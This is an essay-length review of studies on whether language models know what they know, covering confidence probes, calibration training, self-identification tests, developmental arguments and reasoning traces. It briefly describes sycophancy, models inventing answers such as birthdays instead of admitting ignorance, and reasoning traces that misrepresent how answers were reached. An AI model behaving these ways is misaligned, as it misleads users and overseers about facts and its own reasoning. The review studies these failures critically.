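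In one study, researchers first asked each model for its percentage chance of answering a question correctly. The replies had almost no correlation with accuracy ($r = 0.04$). The researchers then added a small set of trainable weights and a probe that turned the model's final activations into a number between 0 and 1, and trained both to predict the original model's accuracy. On categories of question left out of the training, such as philosophy and ophthalmology, the correlation averaged 0.73. It improved for every model and every set of questions.

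This comparison probably overstates what the models learned, because the researchers measured confidence from the models' words before training and from a probe afterwards. Some of the information may already have been in the activations before training. An untrained probe outputs arbitrary numbers, so it couldn't serve as a baseline. Training only the probe, with the model's weights fixed, would have shown how much training those weights added.

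### A model that is reliably wrong

Yax and colleagues wanted to know what the trained confidence was based on. One candidate was the model's accuracy, which they had trained it to predict. Another was output consistency, or how strongly the model favors one option, whether or not that option is right. For a question with $M$ options, they calculated

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M},$$

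where $H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities. Consistency is 0 if the model gives every option the same probability and 1 if it gives one option all of it.

Suppose the question is which city is the capital of Australia, and the options are Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth. A model that has learned the common misconception gives Sydney 97% and each of the others 1%. Its accuracy is 0.01, the probability of Canberra. Its entropy is

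$$-0.97\ln 0.97 - 3(0.01\ln 0.01) \approx 0.168,$$

and since $\ln 4$ is about 1.386, its consistency is $1 - 0.168/1.386$, or 0.88. The table compares it with a model that knows the answer and one that has no idea.

| Model's probabilities | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra 97%, others 1% each | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 25% each | 0.25 | 0 |
| Sydney 97%, others 1% each | 0.01 | 0.88 |

Checking whether a model answers consistently can identify the one that is guessing, but it can't distinguish the model that is right from the one that is reliably wrong. The mistaken model would answer "Sydney" about 97 times in 100, so asking again wouldn't reveal its error.

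On medical topics outside the training set, the trained confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated more strongly with consistency ($r = 0.94$) than with accuracy ($r = 0.81$). Its confidence was high on many questions like the one about Australia, where accuracy was close to zero, and never fell below 25%, the accuracy of a random guess. On arithmetic, its confidence instead correlated more strongly with accuracy ($r = 0.99$) than with consistency ($r = 0.84$). Most of the other models behaved similarly.

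The difference seems to come from how closely the test questions resembled the training questions. The arithmetic test was multiplication by a one-digit number, and the training set included addition and subtraction with one-digit numbers as well as harder multiplication. None of the other medical topics is that similar to ophthalmology. When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, the models' confidence followed consistency instead. Models trained on science or medicine followed consistency on every test, including arithmetic, so arithmetic itself isn't special. Across all the test questions, the less a question resembled those in training, the closer confidence came to consistency ($r = 0.49$).

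Yax and colleagues call the use of consistency "first-person" metacognition, because the model reads a property of its own state. They compare the use of accuracy to a "third-person" judgment, because a model can learn that it is bad at multiplying large numbers the same way an outsider could, by seeing many of its answers. That knowledge helps only with similar questions, while consistency is available for any question. The models also learned to use consistency earlier in training.

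The label "first-person" needs more support. Yax and colleagues found that a probe halfway through the network could also predict consistency, which shows that the models weren't just reading it off the final activations, which feed directly into the answer. But they didn't train one model to predict another's accuracy. When Kadavath and colleagues did this with two models, one of them predicted the other's accuracy as well as the other predicted its own. Consistency may likewise depend largely on features of a question that affect many models.

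It is hard to see how training could remove the remaining blind spot on unfamiliar topics. If the model had usable information that Sydney was wrong, it would presumably have given Sydney a lower probability. Consistency would still be enough to pass the partial-ignorance task that young children find hard. A model that gave the pig and the train a 50% probability each would have a consistency of zero, which correctly marks the answer as unknown.

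The study tested no very large models, and it ran its models in compressed form. Larger models' knowledge of their own accuracy might extend to questions less like those used in training. Larger models would also make fewer mistakes, so their consistency would match their accuracy more closely even if their self-knowledge were no better.

### Does trained confidence carry over?

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) compared models before and after training, using the same format, in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to state a numerical confidence with each answer. For every training question, they sampled ten answers and counted how many agreed with the most common one. They based the target confidence on how often answers with that level of agreement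 were right. For example, if nine out of ten samples agreed but such answers were right only 60% of the time, the target would be about 60%.

After the training, GPT-4.1 mini's AUROC on new school math problems rose from 0.53 to 0.76, and its calibration error fell from 0.75 to 0.04. Its accuracy hardly changed across the subjects in the training data, so the gains didn't come simply from answering more questions correctly. The training taught the model to express in words a signal that researchers could previously get only by sampling many answers.

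Steyvers and colleagues also trained a version on the raw agreement, without checking it against the right answers. AUROC was about the same, but calibration error on the math problems was 0.37 instead of 0.04. The right answers had helped the model choose suitable confidence numbers, while its ability to rank answers came from how consistently it gave them. A model trained on raw agreement should therefore give "Sydney" a high confidence if that is nearly always its answer.

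They then tested whether the skill carried over to a different task, in which the model saw two questions, chose the one it thought it was more likely to answer correctly, and then answered both. Training on numerical ratings didn't improve the models' comparisons, or vice versa, although a person who can rate her confidence in two answers can easily say which she is surer of. The table shows AUROC for GPT-4.1 mini's numerical ratings in three areas not covered in its fine-tuning.

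| Test questions | Before training | Trained on ratings | Trained on comparisons | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Medicine | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Law | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

Training on ratings carried over to new subjects, but the gains were much smaller than on the math problems. It also worsened calibration on the misconceptions, raising the error from 0.10 to 0.18. Training on both tasks gave the best ratings. Llama's ratings also improved with the combination, but its comparisons were slightly worse than after training on comparisons alone.

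Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the models learned two separate routines instead of drawing on one sense of confidence. But the tasks also differ in timing, since a model rates an answer in the same reply that gives it but compares two questions before answering either. Asking for the comparison after both answers would show whether timing explains part of the failure.

### Models that misjudge what they are

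Reinforcement learning gives recent models enormous numbers of tasks and scores them on the results. Some preliminary tests from December 2026 suggest that this practice alone does not give models a good idea of their own abilities. In *LLMs don't know who they are*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong labeled "quick experimental results", Variengien (2026) asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models which model they thought they were. The models had no system prompt, the hidden instructions that normally supply this information in a chatbot.

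The models identified their family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but not their version or their tier, such as Haiku or Opus. Recent models also underestimated their abilities. Claude Fable 5.2 and the smaller model Haiku 5.5 gave themselves similar scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. When Variengien let models search the web and write code to test themselves, their estimates barely changed. Most of the changes came from models working out when their training data ended and assuming they were one of the models released after that date.

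Variengien suggests that models' ideas about themselves come more from text about earlier models than from their own behavior. This would explain why they underestimate themselves, since earlier models were weaker. It also fits how reinforcement learning works. A successful attempt changes the model's parameters to make similar attempts more likely, but it doesn't leave a record of successes and failures that the model can look up. Unless the reward also depends on predicting success, training doesn't require the model to learn how often it succeeds.

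The errors about names are weak evidence about introspection, because a model can learn its version number only from its training data or the prompt. The errors about ability are more interesting, but the index may be a poor way to measure them, because a model has to know how other recent models scored to place itself on the scale, and many of those results appeared after its training data ended. A better test would be to ask a model which of a set of tasks it can complete and then have it try them. Even on such direct questions, models can underrate themselves. In tests by Qian and colleagues, GPT-5 claimed to know a share of economic facts only half as large as the share it could pick out.

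### What each stage supplies

Pretraining seems to supply most of a model's knowledge, along with probabilities that spread out when knowledge is missing. Larger models know more, but even small base models can be well calibrated. Post-training determines whether the spread in probabilities affects the model's answers, and it can make the model abstain more or less often, depending on what is rewarded. Training a model on its own record of right and wrong answers teaches it to report its uncertainty explicitly. In the studies by Yax and Steyvers, this training produced large improvements without increasing model size.

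Model size may still affect how well such training works, since larger models learned more from it in the experiments by Kadavath and colleagues. Scale and targeted training could therefore each achieve little alone but much more together.

Comparisons between released models, such as those by Ackerman, can't separate the effect of scale from that of training aimed at self-knowledge, because newer models can differ from older ones in size, training data and post-training all at once. In their survey of metacognition in language models, Liu and colleagues say the effect of post-training on these abilities is still unclear.

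To separate the effect of scale from that of training, researchers would need at least four models: a small one and a large one, each with and without the same training in self-assessment. The invented AUROC values in the table show why all four are needed.

| | Without self-assessment training | With self-assessment training |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Large model | 0.60 | 0.75 |

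Of the 0.15 gain from the small untrained model to the large trained one, size alone would add nothing, training alone would add 0.05, and the remaining 0.10 would require both. Someone who compared only those two models might credit the gain to scale.

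## Must artificial systems follow the human order of development?

Training a model to admit ignorance makes sense only if the model can learn this without first acquiring whatever children need for it. A skeptic can deny that it can, and can also deny that scale will supply what is missing. The argument has three premises:

1. In humans, explicit metacognition depends on theory of mind and the mind-world distinction.
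2. The same dependence holds for any system that reports its own knowledge, not only for humans.
3. Scaling does not supply theory of mind or the mind-world distinction.

If all three are true, scaling alone can't give a model explicit metacognition. The human evidence gives premise 1 modest support, and premise 3 is in dispute because larger models do better on many false-belief tests. Even if both were certain, they would imply nothing about models without premise 2. Most children learn to speak before they read, and speaking helps them learn to read, but language models learned written language without ever having spoken.

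The studies of children and animals don't test premise 2. Every child in them has a human brain and learned the word "know" from people who already understood minds. Such studies can show that two abilities develop together, or that one usually comes first, but not whether a very different learner could have one without the other. Animals differ from us, but they don't report what they know. A monkey that declines a memory test shows procedural metacognition, which the premise doesn't cover, so it wouldn't be a counterexample even if it bet perfectly on its own memory and had no theory of mind. A counterexample would have to report its own knowledge and lack theory of mind. Language models are the obvious candidates, so we can't assume premise 2 when drawing conclusions about them.

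### The order in which models learn

Models don't generally acquire abilities in the order that children do. Li, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, tested 12 abilities in 230 models that accept both images and text. They arranged the abilities by the psychologist Jean Piaget's stages of child development. In one task, a ball disappears under one of several cups, the cups move, and the model has to locate the ball.

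The models tended to do better on the abilities that children acquire later. The table compares GPT-4o with people on four of them.

| Ability | Stage in children | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing that hidden objects still exist | Early | 53% | 88% |
| Seeing what others see | Middle | 43% | 92% |
| Understanding what others want | Late | 85% | 82% |
| Using tools | Late | 97% | 92% |

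Larger models improved less on most early and middle abilities than on late ones, and they got worse at working out what others see. Scores on several early abilities also correlated only weakly with scores on later ones, so the later abilities did not seem to depend on the early ones.

These models date from early 2025 or before, and some may have failed because they couldn't follow a video. Their success on the later abilities is also questionable. When the researchers altered 45 of the tasks to reverse the correct answer, many models that had passed the original version failed the new one. A model that passes by relying on shortcuts hasn't really acquired the late ability, so it isn't an example of acquiring a late ability without the early ones.

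*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a fixed order should hold when some tasks combine others. The study tested nine models throughout pretraining on 91 small tasks, some of which were combinations. For example, one task might be to turn "run" into "running", another to put a word in capitals, and a third to do both and produce "RUNNING". Models usually learned a combined task after its parts. The overall order was also similar across models trained on different text, with an average rank correlation of 0.81.

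Some orders of development probably hold for many kinds of learner, because one skill contains another. Others may hold only for children, who can watch objects for months before they understand a sentence. Premise 2 is plausible if understanding knowledge is part of reporting ignorance the way forming "running" is part of producing "RUNNING".

### Can a system report ignorance without the idea of knowledge?

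There is a good argument that a system can't recognize its own ignorance before it understands that its picture of the world may fail to match the facts. A child who says "I don't know which toy is in the box" is describing her own relation to a fact, since the box contains a particular toy whatever she thinks. To mean what she says, she has to understand that there is a fact about the toy and that her picture of the box may not match it. Without that understanding, she might still say the words whenever she hesitated, much as a smoke alarm beeps reliably when its battery is low without having any beliefs about the battery.

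This argument is about what the sentence means, so it would apply to a machine as much as to a child. It also implies that someone who understands "I don't know" should understand that a person can feel sure without knowing, that somebody else may know, and that opening the box would answer the question.

The argument is weaker for simple cases, since a child who has seen nothing can admit ignorance without any grasp of false belief.

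The case against premise 2 starts from a model with an internal signal $c$ that tracks its chance of being right. Suppose training rewards the model for following one rule:

$$\text{answer if } c \geq t, \text{ and otherwise output "I don't know".}$$

The rule contains a number and a threshold, but no concept of knowledge, belief or a mind. If $c$ is accurate, the model will still answer "I don't know" at the right times.

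At least one model already works somewhat like this. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied Google's Gemma 3 27B as it rated its confidence in answers to trivia questions. Its ratings separated right answers from wrong ones moderately well (AUROC 0.71). The researchers traced information about confidence from the answer to the line break just after it, and from there to the place where the model states its rating.

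They then checked whether the activations at the line break carried information about confidence or only the content of the answer. They copied these activations from a question on which Gemma had low confidence into one on which it had high confidence. Gemma's rating fell, although the text of the question and answer had not changed. Copying between two high-confidence questions had much less effect. The activations also helped to predict the ratings even after the researchers accounted for the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so the ratings reflected more than how likely the words were.

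Abstention seems to follow a similar signal. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that, given a model's confidence, knowing whether its answer was correct hardly helped predict when it would abstain (AUROC 0.51).

In Gemma, a phrase such as "I'm not sure" reflects an internal signal, and changing that signal changes the model's wording. These results contradict the most extreme skeptical view. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) holds that language models lack metacognition entirely and that such phrases reflect nothing internal.

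Kumaran and colleagues call the signal a form of self-evaluation because it seems to assess how well the answer fits the question. But this assessment, like P(True), is about the world, and the model could make it without representing anything as its own knowledge. The experiments found no concept of knowledge between the signal and the words, though they weren't designed to detect one.

### Does that count as the same capacity?

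Whether Gemma is a counterexample to premise 2 depends on what counts as reporting one's knowledge. If using "I don't know" accurately is enough, a system needs only a signal and a threshold, and the premise is false. If the system must represent its own state *as* knowledge or ignorance and express that in its report, the premise is close to true by definition, because representing something as knowledge requires some idea of knowledge.

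The second reading makes the premise defensible but the conclusion much less important. Even if scaling doesn't produce explicit metacognition, it might still produce models that admit ignorance whenever they should. The skeptical argument seems to rule out such models only if "reporting one's knowledge" has the demanding meaning in the premise and the undemanding one in the conclusion.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, warn against defining an ability by how humans perform it. A model can add by a method unfamiliar to us, as long as the method works for any numbers and isn't just a memorized table of sums. They suggest using human abilities to decide what to look for, but judging a model's competence by how general and flexible its methods are.

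By that standard, the threshold rule is competent within limits. It fails when a model's confidence doesn't match what it knows, as when a model is almost certain that Sydney is the capital of Australia. It also can't do everything that people do with the idea of knowledge.

| Purpose | Is an accurate confidence signal enough? |
|---|---|
| Declining questions the model would get wrong | Yes |
| Passing difficult questions to a person | Yes, if the signal works on that subject |
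| Noticing that a remembered fact may be out of date | Not by itself, since an outdated memory can be strong |
| Telling a user what evidence would settle a question | No, since a number gives no reason for the doubt |
| Deciding whether a user's objection is a good one | No, since the model must treat both views as possibly false |

A model that answers factual questions and refers hard cases to a person has little need to understand what knowledge is. That understanding matters more for a model that gives advice and has to respond to disagreement. *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop*, a post on the Alignment Forum, expresses the hope that better metacognition will catch errors and also reduce sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree too readily with users. A confidence signal could help catch errors, but to be less sycophantic, a model also has to assess whether the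 user has given it a reason to change its answer.

A developer could add a separate rule for each of these purposes, such as one that lowers confidence about who currently holds an office. A model that needed a new rule for each purpose would resemble the table of memorized sums. If one mechanism served all of them and also handled unfamiliar cases, we would have good reason to say that the model had an idea of knowledge, whatever the mechanism was.

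### What is missing, and can scale supply it?

Kosinski's work challenges premise 3. According to Ackerman's summary in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026), Kosinski argues that theory of mind may have emerged as a by-product of models' improving language skills. This is plausible because predicting what a character will say often requires tracking what the character knows.

Even if language learning produces theory of mind, self-knowledge may not follow. Premises 1 and 2 make theory of mind necessary for explicit metacognition, but they don't make it sufficient. In Ackerman's game, GPT-5.2 without a reasoning trace judged its teammate's knowledge almost perfectly but judged its own knowledge no better than chance. Models may have learned to track what others know without learning to treat themselves as players who can also be ignorant.

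In their work on metacognition, Steyvers and Peters report that larger and more sophisticated models tend to have better calibration and sensitivity, and suggest that scaling may improve both. They also find that models and people both tend to be overconfident, and that both can improve with training. The psychologist Asher Koriat theorizes that people feel sure when the candidate answers that come to mind agree. This is similar to measuring a model's confidence by sampling it repeatedly and checking whether its answers agree.

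Calibration can improve with scale simply because an overconfident model gets more answers right, so the improvement may reflect knowledge more than self-knowledge. Better sensitivity is stronger evidence of self-knowledge.

Steyvers and Peters also list important differences between people and models. People are thought to evaluate their judgments through a separate, second-order representation, which models may not form unless a prompt asks for it. Models are also more likely than people to confuse a speaker's belief with their own when interpreting an uncertain statement. The evidence from Gemma makes the first difference less clear, because the model seemed to evaluate its answer before it had to state a rating. The second difference is harder to dismiss, and we would expect it from a system that has a confidence signal but does not reliably track whose confidence it is.

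Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, doubt that experience alone will be enough. They count intellectual humility, or awareness of what one does and doesn't know, as part of wisdom. They accept that models have rudimentary metacognition but point out that models often invent an answer instead of admitting ignorance. Standard training scores a model's outputs, not the reasoning behind them, so a model can learn to imitate a wise person's decisions without learning how to make them.

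Johnson and colleagues also suspect that human metacognition is mainly a product of evolution. If so, current models may lack the necessary architecture, and more training would not make up for it. They propose remedies that could apply whether or not this is right. Developers could reward a model only when it chooses both a suitable strategy and a good answer. They could also add checkpoints that interrupt the model when its confidence is low, or a separate module that checks its output for contradictions.

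Their point about outputs is weaker when the output is a report of confidence. Developers can compare such reports with the model's record of right and wrong answers, and the experiments by Yax and Steyvers produced large gains this way without redesigning the models. But the models in those experiments learned to rate their own answers, which is much easier than deciding whose advice to trust. The squirrel analogy also depends on how much of human metacognition is innate. Heyes and colleagues argue that people learn some of it from one another. If they are right, suitable training might achieve more than the analogy suggests.

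Johnson and colleagues therefore share the skeptic's doubts about scale without relying on premise 2. They base designs on human wisdom but don't claim that every system must develop wisdom the way humans do.

The philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki and his colleagues argue that models lack normative attitudes, which are attitudes about which thoughts and actions are correct. People use these attitudes to regulate themselves and one another. For instance, someone who claims to know something ought to withdraw the claim if she can't support it. On this view, a model that only tracks its chance of being right is missing half of metacognition. Zawidzki and his colleagues see no technical obstacle to giving models these attitudes. They think developers hold back for ethical and political reasons, because a machine with such attitudes might deserve a status like a person's, and companies want to use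 it as a tool.

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) supports a stricter version of this view. It treats the match between a model's internal states and its reports as causal, which doesn't amount to taking part in the practice of giving and asking for reasons. It adds that no behavioral test could show that a model takes part in this practice.

That makes the stricter version impossible to refute by experiment, but also unable to explain experimental results. If normative status makes no difference to behavior, its absence can't explain why a model invents a birthday. Zawidzki and colleagues want to explain models' failures, so they need normative attitudes to have measurable effects.

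A simpler explanation for invented birthdays is that most tests reward guessing. Companies also have a commercial reason to want models that withdraw unsupported claims, so the suggestion that they avoid building such models on ethical grounds needs separate evidence. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) raises a more general objection, that a definition requiring a human capacity will cover only the norms that this capacity produces. Models could develop other ways of holding themselves and each other to standards.

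### Does a reasoning trace let a model interpret itself?

According to Carruthers's one-system theory, people learn about their own minds by interpreting themselves, partly from their inner speech. A model could use its reasoning trace as inner speech, judging its own knowledge from the trace as it would judge anyone else's. That would explain why traces helped models recognize their own ignorance in Ackerman's game, but the traces might also have helped simply by giving the models more steps to work out the answer.

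If a model does interpret its trace, another model that reads the same trace should be able to judge its confidence about as well. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) tested this with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and 270 questions. Without a trace, the model's stated confidence was little better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.56). Making the model reason at length raised this to 0.85. Its confidence became a better guide to correctness even on factual questions where the extra reasoning didn't make the answers more accurate.

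They then gave the trace alone to GPT-4o mini and used the spread of its predictions about the final answer as a measure of uncertainty. This measure's AUROC was 0.84, almost the same as DeepSeek's own. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that confidence improves mainly because models consider alternatives and go back on earlier steps, and GPT-4o mini could be picking up on these behaviors in the trace. For example, a reader can see that the model is undecided when its trace moves from Canberra to Sydney and back.

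Podolak and Verma's results don't establish their conclusion that the model has no hidden sense of confidence that it can read directly. The two models' scores were equally accurate, but the correlation between them was only 0.57, so they often ranked answers differently. GPT-4o mini may also have recognized some wrong answers from its own knowledge. There is also evidence of hidden signals in other models. Kumaran and colleagues changed Gemma's stated confidence without changing any text, and *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that probes could predict from the first few tokens of a trace whether the solution would be right. Such a signal might shape the trace and so reveal the model's doubt to any reader.

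Traces can be misleading, but this doesn't undermine the comparison with Carruthers, because on his theory people misinterpret themselves too. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes models that learned from traces swapped between unrelated math problems. They still solved 82% of problems like those in training, although none of their traces was valid. A model that judged itself by such a trace would often be mistaken.

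Researchers could test the comparison by changing the trace and the internal signal separately. They could first add expressions of doubt to a trace and ask the model how confident it is, then present the same trace as another agent's and ask how confident that agent is. If the model interprets itself as it interprets others, both ratings should fall by about the same amount. If its rating of itself hardly moved, it would be relying on something other than the trace. Copying activations from a low-confidence question into the model, as Kumaran and colleagues did, would then show whether the internal signal was responsible.

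Carruthers allows people to use private evidence, such as feelings, when they interpret themselves, so a private signal wouldn't refute the idea of a single system. Disabling the system would be a better test. Steele and colleagues disabled the part of OLMo-2-7B that it used to answer questions about Anna's belief. Researchers could do the same in a model that has learned to report ignorance, and check that it could still answer ordinary factual questions. If its reports of ignorance became unreliable along with its answers about Anna, that would support a shared system and give premise 2 its first direct evidence from a machine. If the model still said "I don't know" at the right times, accurate reports of ignorance would not require a working theory of mind, at least in that model.
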